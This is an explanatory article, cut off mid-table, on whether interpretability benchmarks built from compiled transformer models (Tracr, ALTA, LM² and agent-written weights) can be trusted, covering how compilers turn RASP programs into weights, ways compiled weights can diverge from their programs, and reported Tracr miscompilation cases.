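# How far interpretability benchmarks built from compiled models can be trusted

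## What a compiled model is and what its label claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers study the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers that pass through it while it runs. They have many methods for producing explanations but few ways to check whether an explanation is right. One remedy is to build test networks from known programs. A researcher writes a short program, a compiler turns it into the weights of a network, and an interpretability method then has to recover all or part of the program from the network alone. A network made this way, without training, is a *compiled model*.

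Benchmarks built from compiled models grade each explanation of a network against the program the network was compiled from. The grades are valid only if the network follows that program in its internal computation as well as its output. A faulty compiler can produce weights that do something else without raising an error, so the match between program and weights needs separate evidence.

### Why explanations are hard to mark

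Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) begin their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by observing that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody has a known correct account of a trained network to check explanations against. The survey adds that different methods use incompatible metrics, and that common practice rewards explanations more for being persuasive than for being faithful to the network.

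A circuit that researchers worked out by hand can substitute for an answer sheet. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such circuits to score ACDC, an algorithm that removes a network's connections one at a time and restores those whose removal noticeably changes the output. One of the hand-made circuits, for a grammatical task in a small language model, has 1,041 connections. Conmy and colleagues warned that this ground truth was "not 100% reliable" because the analysts had probably included unnecessary connections and missed more important ones.

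A network's outputs are also not enough to establish how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They enumerated its sub-networks and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 different ways, all consistent with the activations. The network is tiny, so the counts may not carry over to large models, though Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

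To make a compiled model, researchers first specify a mechanism and then use a compiler to build a network that implements it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes how the best-known compiler for this purpose works, which Google DeepMind released the same year. Understanding the description requires knowing a small programming language and a few parts of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

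### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or (in the examples below) single letters. For each position in the sequence it keeps a vector of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention module and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read the residual stream and add something to it. If $h$ is the residual stream before a layer, with one row for each position, the layer computes

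$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Since each component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the input embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components.

An attention module consists of one or more *attention heads*, which move information between positions. Two matrices describe a head. The first, $W_{QK}$, gives every pair of positions a score, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

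$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(h\,W_{QK}\,h^\top).$$

This table of weights is the attention pattern, $A$. The second matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from the positions it reads and which dimensions of the stream it writes to, so the head's contribution is $A\,h\,W_{OV}$. An MLP applies the same non-linear function to each position's vector separately, so it moves nothing between positions.

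### RASP, and a three-line program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language designed so that its operations correspond to these parts. A RASP variable, called an *s-op* (sequence operator), holds one value for each position of the input. Two s-ops are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations, which correspond to MLPs, act on each position separately, so `3*indices` holds 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

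Moving values between positions takes two operations. `select` compares two s-ops and produces a *selector*, a square table of yes/no entries that shows which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and, for each position, averages the values at the selected positions. If position 0 selects only itself, position 1 selects the first two positions and position 2 selects all three, then aggregating 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. If a position selects nothing, its result is a default value such as 0. A selector becomes an attention pattern, and a select–aggregate pair becomes an attention head.

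The running example of Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")                  # 1 where the token is x, otherwise 0
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)    # each position reads itself and all earlier ones
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)     # the average of is_x over those positions
```

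For the input x a c x, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. Each position averages the values up to and including its own, so the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it. Tracr also computes the weights, which they left outside the scope of their work.

### From program to weights in six steps

Tracr compiles `frac_prevs` as follows.

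1. It traces the program into a graph. The built-in s-ops `tokens` and `indices` are the sources, each operation is a node, and the output `frac_prevs` is the end point.

2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. Here `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to three tokens the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr's rules of thumb may also list values that a variable never takes in practice.

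3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. The comparison that defines `is_x` becomes an MLP. The selector `prevs` becomes the matrix $W_{QK}$ of an attention head, and the aggregation becomes its $W_{OV}$. Some blocks are exact lookup tables, while others only approximate a numerical function.

4. It assigns the blocks to layers. `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and has to come after it. Since every layer starts with attention, `is_x` goes into the first MLP and `frac_prevs` into the second attention module. The first attention module and the second MLP are left with nothing to do. The method respects the order of the computation but sometimes yields a larger network than necessary.

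5. It lays out the residual stream. Each variable gets dimensions of its own, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. At this point the model exists in an intermediate language, Craft, in which every dimension has a name.

6. It converts the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices for a standard transformer without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most trained transformers include.

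DeepMind's README for the software divides the same work into five stages.

Tracr stores variables in two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot vector). A numerical variable gets a single dimension whose magnitude is the value. Averages need the numerical form, so `is_x` and `frac_prevs` take one dimension each. The compiled network of Lindner and colleagues has a 14-dimensional residual stream, of which the other 12 dimensions hold the input. On x a c x, its contents develop like this:

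| Component | Variable computed | Where the result goes | Values on x a c x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | `tokens`, `indices`, a constant 1 | 12 input dimensions | one-hot vectors and the constant |
| Attention 1 | none | nowhere | no change |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | dimension `is_x` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | dimension `frac_prevs` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | nowhere | no change |

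Each input also begins with a special start token, which Tracr uses as a fallback when a row of a RASP selector is empty. The fallback is needed because softmax weights always sum to one, so an attention head can't give every position zero weight. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1, the start token 1/2 and unselected positions 0, then multiplies all scores by 100. After the softmax, practically all the weight is on the selected positions if there are any, and on the start token otherwise.

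### The chain behind a label

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network it runs. The *where* part consists of a circuit and a mapping from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. A benchmark's *label* for a compiled model gives both parts in advance. For `frac_prevs`, the label contains the three-line program, the location of each variable, and the components and connections that make up the circuit.

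That label depends on a series of steps. Someone had a task in mind and wrote a RASP program for it. The compiler turned the program into weights. The benchmark's makers then used the compiler's records to locate each variable, and derived a circuit. An error can enter at any step, even if all the earlier steps were correct.

The program may not perform the intended task. In `frac_prevs`, the comparison `<=` includes the current token. With `<`, the program would return 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 on x a c x, and even a perfect compiler would produce a network that performs a different task. Tracr also accepts only a restricted form of RASP, so existing programs sometimes need rewriting. Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting lists with repeated items joins several selectors with "and" and "or", which Tracr does not support, so Lindner and colleagues replaced it with one that adds a small multiple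 of the position to each item. Each rewrite could introduce a mismatch between program and task. So could generating programs automatically, as in *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs written partly by language models and partly by people. A wrong program does the least harm when a benchmark tests only whether a method recovers the program. It does more harm when the label also includes a description of the task, because a method that interprets the network correctly will then contradict that description.

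The next possible fault is *miscompilation*, in which the compiler finishes without an error but the weights do not do what the program specifies. Suppose Tracr gave the start token a score of 1 instead of 1/2 in the head that computes `frac_prevs`. The start token would then count as one more selected position, with `is_x` equal to 0, and the network would return 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5. The weights would not look broken, and Tracr deliberately gives the start token a score of 1 in the block that counts how many positions a selector picks out.

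Even when a model's outputs are right, a variable may not be in the place or form its label describes. Lindner and colleagues found this when they compressed compiled models by training a matrix to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original network's outputs at each layer. For a sorting program, the compressed network reached almost perfect accuracy, yet the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals (1 would mean the same direction) stayed around 0.8. The original stored each token's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed network apparently stored it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's annotations no longer gave the exact ground truth for such a network. The training after compilation caused the mismatch, so the case does not count against Tracr itself,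 but it shows that high accuracy is weak evidence of where a variable is stored.

The last step, from locations to a circuit, depends partly on how "circuit" is defined. Conmy and colleagues gave the `frac_prevs` network a circuit of 10 connections. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used the same program but counted a part of an attention head as in the circuit if it writes anything other than zero to the residual stream. Scores under the two rules are not comparable, because the first rule yields a list of connections and the second a list of head parts.

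Position information makes the choice harder. The selector `prevs` depends only on `indices`, which are the same for every input of a given length. ACDC normally tests a connection by swapping in activations from another input, which changes nothing when the connection carries only position information. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position embeddings before the algorithm could recover such connections. A benchmark that counts them as part of the circuit will lower a method's score for missing connections that have no effect in the method's own test.

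Errors at this link can spread to later benchmarks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a test with 84 circuits and 163 annotated components, and takes each component's role from the RASP source. Its networks come from InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic models trained by gradient descent to follow the circuits of Tracr models.

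### Agreement at the output and agreement inside

A program and its compiled weights can match in two senses. One is *input-output agreement*, which means that they give the same output for the same input. The example in DeepMind's README includes a minimal check of this. It compiles a program that reverses a list, runs the network on 1, 2, 3, gets 3, 2, 1 and reports success. With three possible tokens and sequences of one to five tokens, this tests one of 363 possible inputs.

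*Mechanism agreement* means that the network computes the program's intermediate variables and uses them where the label places them. A network can compute the variables without using them. In the `frac_prevs` network, the input dimension that marks the token x holds the same information as `is_x`. If the second attention module read that input dimension directly, the outputs would be correct on every input and `is_x` would hold the correct values, but nothing would use them. Overwriting `is_x` with a 1 at the second position of x a c x would expose the difference. A network that follows the program would return 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, while this altered version would still return 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

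Trained networks can solve the same task by different mechanisms. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had RASP programs. On list reversal, the trained network moved the tokens just as the program does but appeared to find the list's length differently. On sorting, the program needs two layers, but one-layer networks reached average accuracies of 99% or more. They had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs, which works because the alphabet is small. Anyone who graded explanations of these networks against the RASP programs would have marked correct explanations wrong.

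Mechanism agreement is therefore the stronger requirement, and most uses of a label need it. Correct model outputs alone are of little use in a benchmark that tests whether a method can find a circuit or where a variable is stored.

### Three ways to check a compiler's work

Software engineers have long faced the same problem with ordinary compilers, and three of their techniques also appear in work on compiled models. All three treat the program as correct, so none can detect a program that performs the wrong task. Each can compare only the final outputs, or also the intermediate variables if the checker knows where to find them.

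*Differential testing* means running two implementations of the same function on many inputs and comparing their outputs. Here the implementations are the RASP program, which Tracr's Python library can run directly, and the compiled network. Any difference proves that at least one of them is faulty, but finding none shows only that they agree on the inputs tested.

*Equivalence checking* establishes that two implementations agree on every input in a stated domain. For the list-reversing network, running all 363 inputs would be enough. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with list length, so beyond small cases the checker has to analyze whole sets of inputs at once. The result holds only within the stated domain, and numerical outputs need a stated tolerance.

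*Translation validation* checks each output of a compiler against its source, instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. After Tracr compiled `frac_prevs`, a separate checker would compare the compiled weights with the program and accept or reject them. Acceptance would cover only this compilation, but it would hold even if Tracr had bugs, as long as the checker was sound.

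## Why a compiled model should match its program, and under what conditions

Induction over the program's operations shows why a model compiled by a tool like Tracr should match its program. The input embedding supplies correct values of `tokens` and `indices`, and the compiler places each operation's block after the blocks it depends on. Suppose the variables an operation reads are correct and are stored in their own dimensions of the residual stream. If the operation's block computes the right result for every value those variables can take, and writes only to the dimensions reserved for that result, then the new variable is correct and the old ones are unchanged. If this holds for every block, every variable in the network is correct, including the output.

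This argument implies that the network should match the program's mechanism as well as its input-output behavior. Tracr builds the attention head for `frac_prevs` to read the dimension `is_x`, so a correct compilation can't produce a network that bypasses `is_x`. However, as Lindner and colleagues mention in passing, Tracr simplifies programs before translating them, for example by combining consecutive elementwise operations into one. If a program multiplies `indices` by 3 and then adds 1, the network may hold only the final result. A label copied from the original source would then list an intermediate variable that has no location in the weights.

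The paper on Tracr describes how each block works but doesn't state or prove a theorem about the whole compiler. The induction also requires every block to be correct, but some blocks only approximate their operation. Whether the approximations are accurate enough depends on the constructions in Lindner and colleagues' appendices.

### Attention and the factor of 100

With Tracr's default factor of 100, the selected positions in an attention head have a score of 100, the start token has 50 and unselected positions have 0. In `frac_prevs`, the second position of x a c x selects itself and the position before it. Its weight on the start token is

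$$\frac{e^{50}}{2e^{100} + e^{50} + 2} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-50} \approx 10^{-22}.$$

Each of the two unselected positions gets an attention weight of about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-100}$, or $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic causes relative errors of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so these weights disappear in the rounding. If a selector row is empty, every position except the start token scores 0 and gets a weight of about $e^{-50}$.

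With a factor of 10 instead of 100, the start token would take $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the attention weight when a single position is selected. At 100, the softmax is rarely the main reason a compiled model fails to match its program.

But the same factor also magnifies errors already in the scores. Tracr's sorting program computes a target position for each token, stores it as a one-hot vector and uses it as the key of a second attention head. If an earlier block left 0.99 instead of 1 in one of these vectors, the score for that position would be 99 instead of 100. In a head that should average two selected positions equally, the weights would then be 0.73 and 0.27, because a score difference of 1 makes one weight $e$ times the other. So how close the softmax comes to exact depends on how accurate the one-hot vectors from earlier blocks are.

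The match between model and program also depends on the start position holding only its own marker and the constant 1. If a block wrote a value there, such as a one-hot 0 for a count, a later selector for zeros would select the start token as if it were part of the input. The block that counts selected positions does write to the start position, so it needs extra weights to subtract that output.

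### Lookup tables and staircases

For a function from one categorical variable to another, Tracr makes the MLP a lookup table. The input vector has a 1 in one dimension, and the weights attached to that dimension lead to the dimension of the answer. If the function has two categorical inputs, the hidden layer has one unit for each pair of values. The unit for value $i$ of the first variable and value $j$ of the second computes

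$$\mathrm{relu}(x_i + y_j - 1), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(a) = \max(0, a).$$

Each hidden unit is 1 if both values in its pair are present and 0 otherwise, and the second layer maps the pair to its answer. Both kinds of table are exact for clean one-hot inputs. The second kind can be large, since two variables with 50 values each need 2,500 hidden units.

A numerical variable has only one dimension, so the MLP can't look up its value directly. Instead, the first layer sorts the input into buckets around the values the compiler has listed for that variable, and the second layer gives each bucket its output. This produces a step function. If $x$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the function is $x^2$, the network returns 0, 1, 4 and 9 at those four values, but at 1.4 it returns 1 rather than 1.96. This is harmless if 1.4 never occurs, and it helps if a rounding error turns 1 into 1.001, because the network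 still returns exactly 1 and the error doesn't spread.

The steps of the staircase can't be vertical, because a network made of such units is continuous. Two units can make a steep ramp:

$$\mathrm{relu}(L(x-t)+1) - \mathrm{relu}(L(x-t)).$$

This expression is 0 up to $t - 1/L$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $t$, and stays at 1 from there. An input on the ramp gets a blend of two answers, so the ramp has to fit between neighbouring input values, which must be at least $1/L$ apart. Values that are closer together need a steeper ramp, and so a larger $L$.

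Tracr has a setting for this trade-off, `mlp_exactness`. According to its documentation, larger values should approximate the function better, very large ones can cause numerical problems, and reasonable values lie between 1 and 100. This guidance doesn't mention input length, although one of Tracr's most useful blocks needs more precision for longer inputs.

### Counting positions by inverting a fraction

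This block computes the *selector width*, the number of positions each position selects. Programs often need it. The list-reversing program in the README uses it to find the length of the list, and the sorting program uses it to count the tokens smaller than a given one.

Attention can average but not count, so the block gets the count from an average. It gives the start token the same score as a selected position. If a position selects $w$ others, the attention weight is now spread equally over $w + 1$ positions. The head reads a variable that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, so it returns

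$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

An MLP then recovers $w = 1/x - 1$. This is a numerical function, so the MLP approximates it with a staircase over the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The distance between neighbouring values is

$$\frac{1}{1+w} - \frac{1}{2+w} = \frac{1}{(1+w)(2+w)}.$$

| Selected positions $w$ | Attention output $x$ | Distance to the value for $w+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/42 |
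| 10 | 1/11 | 1/132 |
| 50 | 1/51 | 1/2,652 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1/10,302 |

The gap shrinks roughly with the square of the count. A ramp with a slope of 100 can fit between neighbouring values up to $w = 8$, where the gap is 1/90, but not at $w = 9$, where it is 1/110. Telling 10 selected positions from 11 takes a slope of at least 132, and telling 100 from 101 takes a slope of over 10,000. If the boundary lies midway between the two values, the ramp has only half the gap and needs twice the slope. The limit on the count comes from the MLP that has to separate the two values, not from the attention head, because ordinary 32-bit precision is more than enough to distinguish 1/11 from 1/12. At least one reported failure went away when the user raised `mlp_exactness`.

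A wrong count can cause errors beyond its own variable. In the sorting program, the count becomes the key of the next attention head, where the factor of 100 amplifies any blend of two values. Testing a compiled sorter on lists of five items therefore reveals little about how it handles lists of fifty, even if the compiler accepts both lengths.

### What has to hold, and what Tracr checks

The induction also needs the program itself to meet several conditions. Tracr enforces some of them, and leaves others to the user.

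| Condition | Example of a breach | What Tracr does |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary doesn't contain the start token | An ordinary token has the same name | Stops with an error |
| The program uses only supported operations | An "or" of two unrelated selectors | Stops with an error in most cases |
| A numerical average is over a 0/1 variable | Averaging the numbers 1 to 5 | Stops with an error |
| Every function is defined on every listed value | $1/x$ where $x$ can be 0 | Skips the value and logs a warning |
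| Each variable has the right encoding | Averaging a one-hot variable | Assumes "categorical" unless told otherwise |
| A categorical aggregate reads at most one position | Copying tokens with `prevs` | Has no general check, since the number depends on the input |
| Program and weights use the same attention mask | Running one with a causal mask and the other without | Has no check |

According to the documentation of Tracr's compile function, the checks miss a few unsupported features, and these can cause silent errors. A program that compiles without an error may therefore still not meet all the conditions of the argument.

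A compiled model can give wrong results when a variable's encoding doesn't suit the way a head aggregates it. Suppose `is_x` were not marked as numerical in `frac_prevs`. Tracr would store it as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for the value 0 and one for the value 1. At the second position of x a c x, the head averages a 1 and a 0. The correct answer is the number 1/2, but the head would write 1/2 into each of the two dimensions, producing a vector that doesn't represent any value of the variable. A lookup table that reads this vector would return half of one answer plus half of another. The same problem occurs when a head copies categorical tokens from two positions at once, which is why Lindner and colleagues allow categorical values only if the head never attends to more than one token.

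A compiled model can also differ from its program when a selector picks no positions. The RASP program may return an empty value, `None`, but the network still has to output some vector there. In *Invalid compilation caused by categorical Aggregate with default=None*, the GitHub user langosco described a program for which the network apparently treats `None` as a 0 and uses it in later computation.

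The mask determines whether a position can read from later ones. In RASP it can by default, while most language models use causal attention, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions. Tracr has a flag for choosing between the two, and the RASP library has a separate flag that sets the mask when the program is run directly. The choice can change a program's output. Under a causal mask, the usual way of finding a list's length returns 1, 2, 3 on a list of three items, because each position counts only the items so far. The reversing program reads from the position given by the length minus the index minus 1, which is now always 0, so it returns 1, 1, 1 on the input 1, 2, 3. If both flags are causal, the program and the network agree, but neither reverses the list. If only the compiler's flag is causal, the program returns 3, 2, 1 and the network returns 1, 1, 1.

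The user has least control over the list of values a variable can take. Lindner and colleagues write that Tracr's rules of thumb always find a superset of these values, but the published code can miss some for averages. For the average of a 0/1 variable over inputs of up to three tokens, it lists 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 and omits 2/3, which `frac_prevs` returns at the third position of x x a. The attention head still computes 2/3 correctly because it needs no list. But if the next operation is an MLP that tests whether the fraction is above 0.6, with a boundary midway between 1/2 and 1, then 2/3 falls into the bucket for 1/2, and the network outputs false where the program outputs true. The check that restricts averages to 0/1 variables also lets through a variable that can be 1/2, because it truncates values to whole numbers first.

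### Why some operations have no construction

Tracr does not support most combinations of selectors with "and" and "or", and the reason shows how a plausible construction can fail. Lindner and colleagues consider adding the scores of two selectors. This works for "and", because positions that satisfy both selectors score 2, all others score at most 1, and the start token can be given a score of 3/2. Multiplied by 100, these scores become 200, at most 100, and 150, so the softmax selects the right positions. For "or", positions that score 1 and positions that score 2 should get equal weight, but after the multiplication a position that satisfies only one selector gets almost no weight whenever another satisfies both.

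Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two selectors read separately stored variables, a single head can compute "or" only if one selector is constant or each splits into a condition on the reading position and a condition on the position it reads from. Outside these cases, no choice of matrix works. A user can get around this by first forming a variable that holds pairs of values, but this requires many more dimensions and additional MLPs. The rewritten program then has intermediate variables that the original lacked, so the label has to match the rewritten version.

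Constructions like these are short pieces of algebra, but people still make mistakes in them. In their acknowledgements, Lindner and colleagues thank a reader on the LessWrong forum for finding a mistake in how an earlier draft of the paper combined selectors with "and". "Correct by construction" refers to the mathematical design, and the code that implements it can have its own faults.

### ALTA: a proof for the MLP and tests for the rest

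Later systems for writing programs into weights handle some of these conditions differently. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a language and compiler that borrow from RASP and Tracr but also allow loops. An ALTA program defines a set of variables, a set of attention heads and one MLP function. The compiled transformer uses the same weights in every layer and runs until a stopping condition holds or it reaches a maximum number of layers. An interpreter also runs the program symbolically. The goal, which the paper states as an equation, is for the transformer's output on an input to equal the interpreter's, "up to the limits of numerical approximation for well formed programs".

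Tracr requires a categorical head to select exactly one position, a condition that can otherwise fail silently. If the head selects no position, or more than one, the interpreter marks the result as undefined and raises an exception as soon as a later operation uses it. This catches the half-and-half vectors described above, but only on inputs run through the interpreter.

The MLP function consists of rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set this variable to that value". Each rule has its own hidden unit. If a rule has $N$ conditions, its unit counts the conditions that hold, subtracts $N - 1$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The unit is therefore 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When the unit is 1, the second layer subtracts 1 from the dimension for the variable's old value and adds 1 to the dimension for the new one.

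The appendix to the preprint *ALTA* (2024) illustrates this with a program for parity, which determines whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. The program passes a running answer from left to right, one position per layer. One of its rules sets the current position's parity to 0 when four conditions hold: the position isn't done, its left neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1, and the position's own bit is 1. The unit then computes $4 - 3 = 1$, and the second layer moves the 1 from "parity = 1" to "parity = 0". If the position's own bit is 0 and the other three conditions hold, the unit computes $3 - 3 = 0$.

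The appendix shows that this works for every assignment $V$ of values to variables:

$$f(e(V)) = e(f_R(V)).$$

Here $e$ turns an assignment into its vector, $f_R$ applies the rules and $f$ is the compiled MLP. This statement covers all inputs and the intermediate variables, so it is stronger than any set of output tests. It assumes that no two rules set the same variable at once. It applies only to categorical variables in a single MLP, and leaves out the rules that reset the outputs of attention heads. Numerical variables first pass through extra layers that round them to listed buckets, and attention again relies on a factor of 100 in the softmax.

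For whole networks, Shaw and colleagues report tests of the output:

- On parity, compiled versions of three different programs got every test sequence of 21 to 40 bits right.
- On addition, the compiled model was right on all sampled pairs of numbers with 1 to 50 digits.
- On SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the model has to turn into sequences of actions, the compiled model was right on every example in the dataset.

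SCAN is the hardest of these for a compiler. The program can need up to 512 layers, so small errors would have many chances to build up. It also allows more than $10^{60}$ combinations of variable values, which would be impossible to list in a table, but the rules fit into fewer than 2,000 hidden units. A perfect score on this task is good evidence that the compiler works for large programs that use categorical variables. The reported tests don't compare the network's intermediate activations with the interpreter's variable values, even though the interpreter records every variable after every step.

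In another experiment in the same paper, Shaw and colleagues took each parity program and removed every part that made no difference on a training set of sequences of up to 20 bits. The reduced programs agree with the originals on all of those sequences. One of them, which counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd, fails when a sequence contains more than 20 ones. Another fails on every position beyond the 20th. Output tests that stopped at 20 bits would not have distinguished the reduced networks from the originals.

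### LM²: exactness from whole numbers

Tracr's approximations come largely from fractions. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) avoid fractions in the compiled computation. They trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, converted its weights to whole numbers and compiled it into extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a conversational language model. The program here is the whole-number version of the network, and the compiled layers have to reproduce its output exactly.

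The host model calculates in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly but skips some larger ones. Each hidden unit of the story writer outputs 1 if a sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, two units of the host's MLP compute this without any ramp problem:

$$[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{relu}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(z - \theta).$$

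The result is exact if no intermediate number exceeds 256. Let $\ell$ and $u$ be the smallest and largest possible values of $z$. The formula above needs $u - \theta + 1 \le 256$, and a mirrored version needs $\theta - \ell \le 256$. The two left-hand sides add up to $u - \ell + 1$, so at least one of these inequalities holds whenever $u - \ell \le 511$. Chawla and Dhiman designed the network to keep $u - \ell$ within that limit. The first layer adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so its range is 336. Units in the next two layers have at most 500 non-zero weights of 1 or −1, so their range is at most 500. The compiler also splits long sums so that partial results stay within bounds.

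This reasoning holds for every input, and anyone can check it from the weights. The tests look for faults in the code. Chawla and Dhiman compared the compiled circuit with the whole-number reference while rounding every step to bfloat16. They also ran the merged model for 300 characters, once alone and once after ordinary conversation, and checked the stories in a recorded demonstration. Everything matched, both in this model and in a larger one with a 4-billion-parameter host. They add that these tests don't cover every possible sequence. The first layer alone reads 24 symbols from an alphabet of 64, which allows about $10^{43}$ combinations.

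The merge changed the host model slightly. On 16 prompts, the average divergence between its predictions before and after was $6.65 \times 10^{-4}$, and 15 continuations stayed identical. With the larger host, 11 of 16 stayed identical. So the exactness applies only to the compiled story writer, not to the host model.

The drawback of LM² as a source of benchmark labels is that training produced the story writer's algorithm, rather than a person. A perfect match with the reference shows where each of the reference's units sits in the larger network, but not what the units mean. Compilers could still use the same kind of range calculation. A compiler that kept its variables to bounded whole numbers could give a similar guarantee for a program that people can read, but it would have to give up operations like Tracr's averages.

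### Weights written by an agent, without a compiler

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write code that sets a transformer's weights directly, without a compiler or training. The agent tested each version on 200 visible examples and revised it over 30 to 50 rounds. Mehta and colleagues then tested the result on 2,000 hidden examples. Their 13 algorithmic tasks included five-digit addition, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

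Three models from Anthropic served as agents, with two runs per task and therefore 26 runs each:

| Agent | Runs with 100% on visible examples | Runs with 100% on hidden examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 | 25 |

One Sonnet run produced a network that passed all 200 visible tests and failed at least one of the 2,000 hidden ones. The agent had revised its work against the visible examples, so they are weaker evidence than 200 fresh ones would be. Passing 2,000 fresh random tests gives about 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than 0.15% of inputs of the same kind. For five-digit addition, which has ten billion possible pairs, that allows millions of errors. For another task, converting numbers from 0 to 255 to binary, a test could cover all 256 inputs. Mehta and colleagues caution that a perfect score doesn't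 guarantee correct outputs on every input.

Mehta and colleagues also looked for evidence about the mechanism by rerunning the agents' code on altered task data. If the weights changed, that would suggest an agent had fitted them to examples. For Opus, 1,303 of 1,334 versions passed and the other 31 could not be checked. For Sonnet, the weights depended on the data in 84 of 1,341 versions, and another 215 could not be checked. This test can expose hidden training, but a network can pass it and still work differently from the agent's description.

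As a further check on the description, Opus 5.5 summarised the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the network from the summary. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100% on the hidden examples, but so did the control networks, which a session built without any summary, so accuracy doesn't show whether the summaries were right. Size is more informative, because the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for the controls. The summaries evidently conveyed some of the design, but two networks of similar size can still store different variables in different places.

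A benchmark built this way would have to take its labels from the agent's own account of the weights. Tracr and ALTA start from a program that anyone can run separately, so a tester can compare each variable in the program with the network. Here the only independent reference is the correct answer to the task, which a tester can use to check the network's output but not its mechanism.

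## Reported cases in which the weights disagreed with the program

Tracr has compiled several programs without reporting an error into networks that gave wrong outputs. Most of the public evidence comes from langosco's *RASP validator fails for some programs* (2023), issue 11 in Tracr's GitHub repository, google-deepmind/tracr. Four cases appeared in the thread between November 2023 and January 2024. One program computes a running sum, and another chains two aggregates. The other two cases are in pull requests (proposed code changes) 13 and 14. The chained-aggregate case later got its own issue, number 25.

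The posts include complete code and the outputs of both program and network for the running sum and the chained aggregates, so anyone can trace these two programs through the compiler by hand and see where they go wrong.

### A running sum that adds up wrongly

The first program averages all tokens up to the current position and multiplies the average by the number of tokens so far:

```
before = select(indices, indices, <=)
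means = aggregate(before, tokens)
sums = means * (indices + 1)
```

On the input 3, 2, 1, 1, the averages are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.75, so the program returns 3, 5, 6, 7. The compiled network returned 3, 4, 3, 4. The thread doesn't give a cause, but one reconstructed from Tracr's published code yields all four reported numbers.

The program doesn't mark `means` as numerical, so Tracr stores it as categorical, with dimensions only for the values that the tokens have. These are 1, 2 and 3, so there is no dimension for 2.5. At the second position, the attention head averages the one-hot vectors for 3 and 2, which puts 1/2 in each of those two dimensions.

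The next block is a two-input lookup table for multiplication. At the second position the multiplier is 2, so the hidden units for that multiplier pass on the entries of `means`, and all other units give 0. The result is 1/2 in each of the dimensions for 4 (2 × 2) and 6 (3 × 2), and 0 in the dimension for the correct answer, 5. Tracr outputs the value with the largest entry and takes the first when there is a tie, so it outputs 4.

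| Tokens so far | `means` in the dimensions for 1, 2, 3 | Non-zero entries of `sums` | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 for "3" | 3 | 3 |
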